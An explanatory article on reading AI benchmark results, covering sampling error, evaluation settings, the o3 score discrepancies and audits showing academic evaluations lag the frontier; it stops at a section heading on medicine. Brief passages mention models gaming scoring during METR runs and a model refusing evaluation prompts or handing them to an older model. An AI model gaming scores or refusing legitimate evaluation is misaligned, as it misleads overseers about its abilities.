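# Outdated benchmark results and unpublished runs in AI capability evaluation

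## What a benchmark figure records

AI capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring its work. Evaluators usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. Developers quote benchmark figures when they release a model, and journalists and officials often take the same figures as evidence of what AI in general can do.

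That second use has two problems. A figure describes one model, run in one way, on one date. Developers release better models every few weeks or months, so a figure can be accurate for its model but out of date as a description of what AI can do. Evaluators also publish only some of their results, so the figures a reader can find may be an incomplete set. Following one figure from the beginning helps show where both problems come from.

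### From questions to a percentage

Suppose a research group wants to know how well language models understand contracts. It writes 500 multiple-choice questions with four options each and awards a point for each reply that ends with the correct letter. It picks a model and decides how to word the prompt, whether the model may search the web and how long it may reason before answering. To catch bugs, the group tests the setup on a few practice questions that don't count toward the score. A script then sends the 500 questions to the model and marks the replies. This is a run, which means one execution of a model on a benchmark under stated settings. The model answers 350 questions correctly, and the group publishes a score of 70%.

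Evaluations of longer tasks follow much the same steps, but more can go wrong. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Staff first adjust the set-up on a small "dev set" of tasks. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a separate test set, about a thousand runs in all, and check for cases where the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because infrastructure fails and some tasks need fixing.

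The 70% score would have been slightly different with another 500 questions of the same kind. The replies also vary, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, therefore treats a score as a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. This noise is sampling error, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate it. For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the group's result runs from about 66% to 74%.

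Even an interval of 4 points either way is too narrow if the questions come in groups. If there are ten questions about each of 50 contracts, a model that misreads one contract may get several questions wrong at once, so the 500 questions carry less information than 500 unrelated ones would. On MGSM, which poses the same maths questions in several languages, Miller's correction for grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A similar correction would widen the contract interval to about 7.5 points either way.

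Repeating the run averages out the randomness in the replies but not the luck of which questions the group wrote. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Answering each question twice then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

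This matters most when someone ranks two models. Miller gives an example with two invented models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought". Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a maths benchmark, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a coding benchmark and by 2.7 on MGSM. Although Dreadnought leads on two of the three benchmarks, only Galleon's lead, measured on 5,000 questions, is clearly larger than the noise. The coding benchmark has only 164 questions, and the interval around Dreadnought's lead runs from 7.2 points in its favour to 1.0 in Galleon's. The MGSM lead is similarly uncertain.

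### The bundle behind the number

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in the questions and the model's replies, but not for the evaluators' decisions about how to run the test, which can matter more. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The research group Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark 16 times and averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings but can't say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

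A benchmark score applies to one snapshot of a model, run with a particular scaffold and settings on a particular version of the benchmark, on a particular date. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, whereas a product name such as "ChatGPT" can cover different models from one month to the next. One properly labelled record in Epoch AI's data gives a score of 0.19 for "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07_medium" on "FrontierMath-2025-02-28-Private". The first label contains the model, the date of the snapshot and the reasoning effort, and the second contains the benchmark, its version and the fact that the questions are private. The same snapshot at the same effort scored 0.78 on a mock maths competition, so a score quoted without the name of its test can mislead.

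The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. A multiple-choice test barely needs one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that the scaffold has a huge effect on benchmarks where the model acts as an agent, editing files or running programs. Elicitation means choosing the prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. Two competent teams can elicit quite different performance from the same snapshot.

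A benchmark figure also reflects details of the setup that are easy to overlook. If the test software stops a program the moment it exceeds its memory allowance, a brief spike can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent benchmark, under six resource configurations to measure this effect, after noticing that the benchmark's public leaderboard enforces its limits more leniently. The company that hosts a model can also affect the score. The software developer Simon Willison points out that third-party hosts of openly available models sometimes get the conventions for calling tools wrong, with results that are hard to diagnose. The scoring rule can outweigh everything else. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would earn 25%, because the model often failed to give its answer in the required form.

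### Two rulers for comparing models

A single benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, it can no longer distinguish between them, which evaluators call saturation. Comparisons across several years therefore need a measure that covers a wider range of difficulty, and two are widely used.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's documentation) into a single scale of general capability. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using results from different models on the same benchmarks. Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, since Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience.

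The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which models a benchmark score as σ(α(C − D)). C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%, and α controls how steeply the score rises around that point. The curve flattens at both ends, so a benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard reveals little about a model. The equation treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In their data, Claude models scored above the prediction on a coding benchmark and below it on one that involves images. Epoch AI explains that the index also uses each model's highest score across settings on each benchmark, so it tends to reflect what a model can do when set up well.

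The other measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers estimate how long human experts take on each task, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which, on that curve, the model's chance of success is 50%.

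A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the horizon may be very different for other work.

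The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Time horizons and the ECI do agree fairly well. At the ECI's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

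### Four dates

Every figure has four dates: when the model was released, when it was tested, when the result was published and when someone reads it. Suppose a developer released the contract-reading model in January 2025. The group tested it that April and published the result in February 2026, and a lawyer reads the paper in December 2026.

Between January and April, the developer or a rival may have released a newer model. The group may also have chosen a cheaper model from the start. Either can create a frontier gap, which is the difference in capability between the model tested and the best public model on the day of the test.

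Between April and February the group checks its data, writes the paper and waits for reviewers, while new models keep coming out. The time from a model's release to publication is the model age. Here it is thirteen months, but it is longer in some kinds of research. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that randomised controlled trials evaluated models 4.6 quarters older than those in its reference group of studies. Readers often can't separate the delay before the test from the delay after it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic evaluations of language models, found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated when the testing took place.

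A benchmark figure stays the same after publication, while newer models get higher results. Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives an example from her own forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and she guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, METR had an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was extremely uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. Cotra works at METR and follows these figures as part of her job, but a reader who saw the five-hour figure in a magazine that spring would have had no reason to doubt that it was current.

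The test can also change after publication. Reviewers of FrontierMath found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version's lower three tiers, and Epoch AI now rescales the old scores to allow for them. ECI values shift slightly whenever new data enters the fit, even for models with no new results. Evaluators also publish newer work. In August 2026, the latest update listed on METR's time-horizon page dated from May. By 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had succeeded that page.

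### Outdated figures and missing figures

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented but typical case. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The model does badly, and the abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it reasonably decides that AI can't diagnose patients. Nobody has reported a false result, but the abstract's conclusion and the newspaper both omit the model's name and settings, so a finding about one configuration becomes a class-level claim, a conclusion about AI as a whole. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in this literature make such claims.

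An outdated figure isn't necessarily misleading. A newer model might fail at diagnosis too, but only a new test can show whether it does.

Suppose the contract group also tested three other models and never released the results. The paper may contain no sign of these unpublished runs. A reader who knows the relevant dates can give an old result less weight, but can't calculate a missing result from the published figures.

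The reason a result is missing affects whether the record is biased. METR tells readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. In August 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. It cites limited capacity, and its policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. Such gaps make the record incomplete but don't obviously bias it. A developer that tests several private variants and publishes the best score biases the record upward through selective reporting, in which the decision to publish depends on the results.

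The two problems also make each other worse. When the newest model has no published figure, an older model stays at the top of the chart, and the chart looks more current than it is.

### Who publishes, and why

Most people first see a new model's benchmark scores in its announcement. The developer produces those scores, and good ones help to sell the model. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results, but when it compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, most matched closely, and systematic exaggeration appeared to be rare. This comparison supports the accuracy of the scores that developers chose to publish on one benchmark, but provides no evidence about the scores they left out.

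Independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI don't sell models, but their work brings them grants and influence over how people understand AI. Philanthropic money pays for most of Epoch AI's benchmarking. METR prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI, though it also tests some models out of curiosity. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post that argues for outside auditors, says that the wider community cites figures from Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis less often than figures from other sources.

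Academics who evaluate models gain publications and citations, and they ask questions that few others ask, such as how a model handles a particular medical specialty. Leaderboards are public rankings, often run by a benchmark's creators, that bring the benchmark attention and a steady supply of new entries. Both academics and leaderboards depend on access to models that others control.

Government institutes want figures that can support purchasing and regulation. NIST, the US standards institute, has used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate better ways of calculating uncertainty. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that in July 2026 NIST also began a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened draft guidance for people who run benchmarks for comment until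 March 2026. The guidance starts from the position that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

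## Identifying the model and settings behind a figure

Evaluators have no common format for reporting a run, so readers often have to work out from several documents which model someone tested and how, and sometimes they can't. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the version label on the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, trying to decide which score to cite, and still weren't sure whether the scores were comparable.

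### What to look for, and where

Six details matter most: the snapshot, the reasoning mode, the tools, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

Research papers usually give the snapshot in the methods section or an appendix. The appendix of *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper about where long reasoning fails, lists "o3-2025-04-16" rather than just "o3". It also gives the reasoning effort (medium) and the number of runs (three).

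The reasoning mode, which developers often call effort, controls how long a model thinks before it answers. Release announcements usually state it beside the score or in a note under the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports the maximum score at any effort. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores from the highest available effort unless the table marks an exception. The two rules give different results when a model does worse with more effort. For example, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Claude Fable 5, two days after publication to show that the model did best on one benchmark at "high" effort rather than "max".

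Reasoning effort can also change a score a lot. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that an older model's score on an internal cybersecurity test had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol was listed at 5.5% in one copy and 11.5% in a later one. OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and its page now lists 5.5% again.

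Tool use often appears in the benchmark's label, as in "Humanity's Last Exam (with tools)". The scaffold is more likely to be in a footnote or the system card. For example, an OpenAI footnote reproduces an instruction for GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code" on the coding benchmark FrontierCode.

The number of attempts may be in a footnote or the main text. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. Comparing one model's single-attempt score with the other's four-attempt score would badly misstate the gap between them.

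Computing budgets are the hardest to find. None of the eight agent-benchmark papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited gave the cost of running the models. Independent evaluators are often a better source. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes the full prompt and a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem. Epoch AI raised that limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly reached the old one. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels its result "Max, Default Fallback" and gives an average cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task.

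### The two versions of o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, with record scores on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for AI, and FrontierMath consists of unpublished maths problems that can take researchers hours or days. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and within a week outside testers had measured much lower scores.

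The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark. It tested the preview for *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the released model for *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI itself tested the preview on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported a score of just over 25%, when other models scored less than 2%. Crouse, in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

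| Benchmark | Model | Settings | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | 6 samples per task | 100 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | 1,024 samples per task | same 100 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released o3 | Low effort | 100, same set | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released o3 | Medium effort | 100, same set | 53% |
| FrontierMath | o3 preview | OpenAI's internal setup | Probably 180 | Just over 25% |
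| FrontierMath | Released o3 | Epoch AI's setup | 290 | About 10% |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, with further training for chat and product use. The preview's training data included 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, but OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released model directly on the benchmark.

The computing budget had changed too. In the two preview runs on ARC-AGI-1, which used the same model and the same 100 tasks, using about 172 times as much computing raised the score by about 12 points and, by ARC Prize's current estimate, the cost from $26 to $4,560 per task. OpenAI didn't offer the preview's level of computing with the released model. The 23-point gap between the cheaper preview run and the released model at medium effort therefore reflects both a different model and a smaller budget, and ARC Prize's figures don't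 show how much each contributed.

Missing answers explain little of that gap. At medium effort, the released o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Getting all seven right would have raised the score only to 60%. At high effort, the model answered just 37 tasks, with 82% accuracy. The tasks that finished first tended to be easier, so the 82% doesn't show that the released model roughly matched the preview. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize left the high-effort runs off its leaderboard.

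The FrontierMath questions may also have changed. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power or an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own run used 290. The new questions alone probably don't explain the drop. Scoring 25% on the earlier set means solving 45 problems, and if the larger set still contained all 45, solving only those would have given a score of about 16%.

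Business Ghana reported that OpenAI's original December results included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's 10%. If the preview scored about 10% under more ordinary settings, the scaffold and computing budget could account for most of the difference between 10% and 25%. The 25% could be accurate for OpenAI's run and still be a poor guide to what customers would get in April.

### How far settings can move a score

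Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that four software libraries for running GPQA Diamond all use different prompts, and that their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. These differences mattered little for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80% as Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature, which is within the noise for a benchmark of 198 questions.

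Changing the scaffold had a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, it made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI finds that weaker models are especially sensitive to the scaffold. Stronger models can be affected too. Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one.

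The API through which test software sends requests to a model can matter as much. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API. On tau-bench, where a model has to deal with a simulated user, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own API and the standard one.

Epoch AI also ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, and every model's scores differed between hosts. Some hosts returned empty replies or cut them off early. In one case, Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Someone unaware of the fault might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help. Some of the variation arose because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids. Hosts also had more trouble with newer models,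 so the first independent scores for a new open model need particular caution.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured sources of variation that evaluators seldom report. They tested nine small open models (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) on maths benchmarks. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, moved scores by 5 to 15 percentage points. Changing the temperature moved them by up to 15 points, and changing top_p, which excludes the least likely words, by up to 8. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed scores by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Switching between two evaluation programs usually changed scores by only 1 or 2 points, although one model's score fell from 22.2% to 17.7%.

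These effects are so large partly because two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points on the 30-question test but only 0.3 on a 500-question test. These results don't show that every benchmark score could be off by 15 points. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran a family of models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, they found no statistically significant improvement over the original model. They recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks.

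Developers still use small benchmarks to compare frontier models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 43 problems, two of them public, so each of the 41 private problems is worth 2.4 points. Forlini found that the score for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% in little more than a day. The first change amounts to four problems. The page has since returned to 87.8%, so anyone who quotes a release table should note the date they read it.

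### Names that cover more than one model

A name such as "gpt-4o" is an alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot without telling anyone. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two papers written six months apart may both report results for "gpt-4o" but have tested different models, so they ask evaluators to give the date of each run. A name can also cover different versions at once. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the version in its API.

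Safety filters can also change which model produces a score. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, but when a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This shows up in R&D World's (2026) comparison of Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores, with 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score listed for Fable 5 could have been Opus 4.8's.

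A result can still be useful when the paper doesn't name the snapshot. If the paper gives the date of the run, a reader can look up which snapshots were available then. If it gives only a publication date, the snapshot must be older than that. Suppose two papers, six months apart, report scores of 62% and 70% for "GPT-4o" on the same benchmark. The second result shows that someone got 70% from a model with that name, but not that GPT-4o improved, since the second team may have used a better scaffold. The first result is also poor evidence that GPT-4o couldn't reach 70% at the time, because another snapshot or setup might have done better.

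### Checking a release table

Anthropic's November 2026 table for Claude Fable 5.2 lists the model's score on FrontierCode 2.0 as 49.1%. The table and its notes contain some of the details needed to interpret that score and the others in the table.

| Detail | What the table and its notes give |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Product name only; the dated snapshot is missing |
| Reasoning mode | Highest available effort, with exceptions marked |
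| Tools | Given for two benchmarks |
| Scaffold | Missing |
| Number of attempts | Missing |
| Computing budget | Missing, apart from effort |
| Date of the runs | Missing |
| Safeguards | On for Claude models unless marked; the share of requests that another model answered is missing |

The marked exceptions are easy to overlook. Fable 5.2's column includes two cybersecurity scores and a protein-design score that belong to Mythos 5.2. In the FrontierCode row, Fable 5.2 ran at "xhigh" effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium. Anthropic refers readers to the system card for its methods, so that is the next place to look for the scaffold and number of attempts.

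Comparing the table with a competitor's can also reveal different scores for the same model. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, Anthropic reports 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI reports 64.6% in its own announcement. Both companies report 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, and neither table includes an explanation for the Astra difference. Fable 5.2, at 74.6%, leads Astra by 6.5 points using Anthropic's figure for Astra and by 10 points using OpenAI's.

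## Working out how old a published result is

Once readers know which model produced a figure, they can use model age and the frontier gap to judge how dated it is. Calculating model age requires only the model's release date and the result's publication date. Calculating the frontier gap also requires a test date and a capability scale such as the ECI.

Suppose a journal article from March 2026 reports a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The model age is about 13 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142 in the version of the ECI that Gringras and Salahshoor used for their audit. If the test took place in September 2025, when the best public model was GPT-5 with a score of 150, the frontier gap is 8 points.

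If the article leaves out the test date, a reader can still narrow it down. The test can't have happened before the model's release, and many journals print the date they received the manuscript. The test came before that date too, unless it was of a newer model added during revision, which occasionally happens. If the journal received this article on 1 October 2025, the test took place between February and September. GPT-5 came out in August, and the gap would be smaller if the test came before then, so 8 points is the upper limit.

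Model age and the frontier gap can disagree. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so they are always the same age, but Opus has the higher ECI score. Model age also grows while a paper waits for publication, whereas the frontier gap is fixed on the day of the test. A paper with a gap of zero can therefore still describe an overtaken model by the time people read it. Gringras and Salahshoor have built a free web tool, FrontierLag, that estimates a paper's gap from its DOI, the article's permanent identifier.

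### The gap across thousands of papers

For their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts and pick out papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a number. That left 18,574 evaluations in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other areas. If a paper tested several models, they counted the one with the highest ECI score, which favours the paper.

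The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a later, higher-tier model from the same company. About 17% of the papers had tested the best public model of the day, while a quarter were more than 16.7 points behind. The median was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. It was also 12.63 in journals, but 2.91 among preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review.

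The gap also widened by an average of 4.07 points a year, though not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. GPT-4 was the most common model in the 2024 papers, and it was still close to the frontier when most of those tests took place. Many researchers then kept using it. In early 2026 the two most common models were GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-4, released in March 2023.

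Gringras and Salahshoor found a result in the same direction with two other capability scales, one based on people's votes between pairs of answers and the other on a different set of benchmarks. The ECI can be too low for models built for one specialty, but this hardly affects the audit, because only 11 of the 12,668 papers had a coding specialist as their main model and none had a model tuned for medicine, law or teaching.

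### What the missing test dates do to the result

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They repeated the calculation with other delays, keeping the real date wherever a paper gave one.

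| Assumed delay from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Widening per year (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

A longer assumed delay implies an earlier test date, when the best public model was weaker, so the gap shrinks. The gap is positive and widening in every row, but the median gap in the first row is almost four times that in the last.

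The 180-day figure is roughly the usual time between submitting a paper and publishing it, so it leaves no time for analysing the results and writing them up. For journal articles, the real tests were probably earlier and the real gaps smaller. For preprints, the tests were probably later and the gaps larger, since researchers can post a preprint as soon as they finish writing it. In the 365-day row, the assumed test date for 5,359 papers fell before the model's release, so the calculation used the release date instead, when the gap is normally smallest.

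Among the 746 papers that gave a usable test date and had a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may mean that 180 days is too short, or that researchers who record their test dates tend to choose newer models. Applying the 180-day assumption to those 746 papers would help separate the two explanations. If their median rose to about 10, the assumption would explain the difference.

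Papers that say only "ChatGPT" add more uncertainty. The audit treats the name as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older model behind the free service in 2023. It counts 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 as testing GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of them use the name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the rest say "ChatGPT" without a version. Excluding every paper with an unversioned "ChatGPT" lowers the overall median to 7.49. Assuming instead that each team used the best model then available in ChatGPT, including to paying subscribers, lowers it to 2.21.

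That last assumption is too generous. Gringras and Salahshoor found 75 papers that ran their tests after GPT-4o's release, mentioned only "ChatGPT" in the abstract and named the model in the full text. In 46 of them, the model was older than GPT-4o. But the audit's own assumption can only be too harsh or about right. In 189 papers where the full text settled the matter, it overstated the gap in 119 and never understated it.

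Most of these corrections would lower the estimate, so 10.45 is probably too high. The audit is good evidence that academic evaluations tend to lag behind the frontier, but weaker evidence that they typically lag by a whole model generation.

### Smaller models, missing settings and broad claims

Gringras and Salahshoor use "temporal lag" for the part of a frontier gap that comes from testing an old model, and "tier lag" for the part that comes from choosing a smaller one, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. They found 4,014 papers that tested a model when a better sibling, released within 90 days of it, was already available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points.

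The tier-lag figure mostly reflects how many researchers used GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was available. It had to be positive, since a paper only qualified if a better sibling existed. One pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, accounts for 2,588 of the 4,014 papers. Their release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI dates GPT-4 a day earlier. Using that date takes the pair outside the 90-day window and lowers the median to 8.54. On Artificial Analysis's scale, the median difference is zero.

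The ECI gap doesn't include the effect of weak settings, and readers can rarely estimate that effect because papers leave the settings out. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. Of the full texts about models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Prompting was reported more often, at 71.9%. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. These rates measure disclosure, not the quality of testing, because a paper may have used excellent settings without describing them.

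An estimated 52.5% of abstracts make class-level claims. This figure comes from a language model's reading of 18,565 abstracts, corrected for its errors on 231 papers that two people also coded. Using only one person's labels gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose are used. In the uncorrected data, the odds of such a claim rise by about 23% with each year of publication.

Some of these broad claims have a reasonable basis. Tests of a dozen leading models can support a broader claim about language models than a test of GPT-4o mini alone, but the audit counts both the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also looked for papers with several problems at once. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, used basic settings or left important ones out, and made a class-level claim with no human comparison. The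 share rises to 36.8% if the last condition requires only a class-level claim or a missing human comparison, rather than both.

### Where the delay arises

Most of the delay between a model's release and the publication of its results comes before peer review. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with one another or with another standard. The median age of the newest model in each was 474 days (15.6 months).

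The median age of the models rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. The early figures are low partly because researchers had few older chatbots to test. The share of papers published after the release of a successor, meaning a newer model in the same developer's line, kept rising, from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026.

Gabashvili found usable submission dates for 545 journal articles. At the median, the newest model an article tested was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Of these articles, 538 tested a model with a known successor, and 494 of those appeared after the successor's release. In 398 of the 494 (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

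Faster peer review would help, but most articles would still be about an overtaken model. If the journals had published every manuscript on the day they received it, the share of articles about an overtaken model would have fallen from 92% to 74%, and the typical article would have appeared about four and a half months sooner.

Journal delays also explain little of the difference between the most and least dated articles. In the quarter of articles with the oldest models for their year, the average model was 939 days old at publication, compared with 220 days in the quarter with the newest. About 84% of that difference already existed at submission.

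The 299 days before submission include any delay before the team chose the model, as well as testing, analysis and writing. They can also include months at other journals that rejected the paper, so the 80.6% figure somewhat understates what quicker editorial decisions could save. Gabashvili could find submission dates for only about a third of the journal articles, and the rest may follow a different pattern.

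Models in human-graded studies were a median of 314.5 days old at submission or preprint posting, compared with 261 days in automated ones. Experts grade answers more slowly than software does, which might explain the difference, but it could easily be due to chance. Gabashvili could identify the type of grading in only 278 of 688 publications.

The newest model in a preprint had a median age of 218 days at posting, 81 days less than the newest model in a journal article at submission. After Gabashvili adjusted for the year and the way each paper entered the sample, the average difference was 109 days. The preprints and journal articles were mostly different studies, so teams that post preprints may work faster or choose newer models, and posting a journal article early wouldn't necessarily make its model 109 days younger.

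Skipping peer review would speed up publication but remove an independent check. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the UCLA law professor Julia Powles argues for peer-reviewed studies because the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. A team can avoid most of this trade-off by posting a preprint and then submitting it to a journal, provided readers can tell which version they have.

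### Medicine, where researchers do switch models

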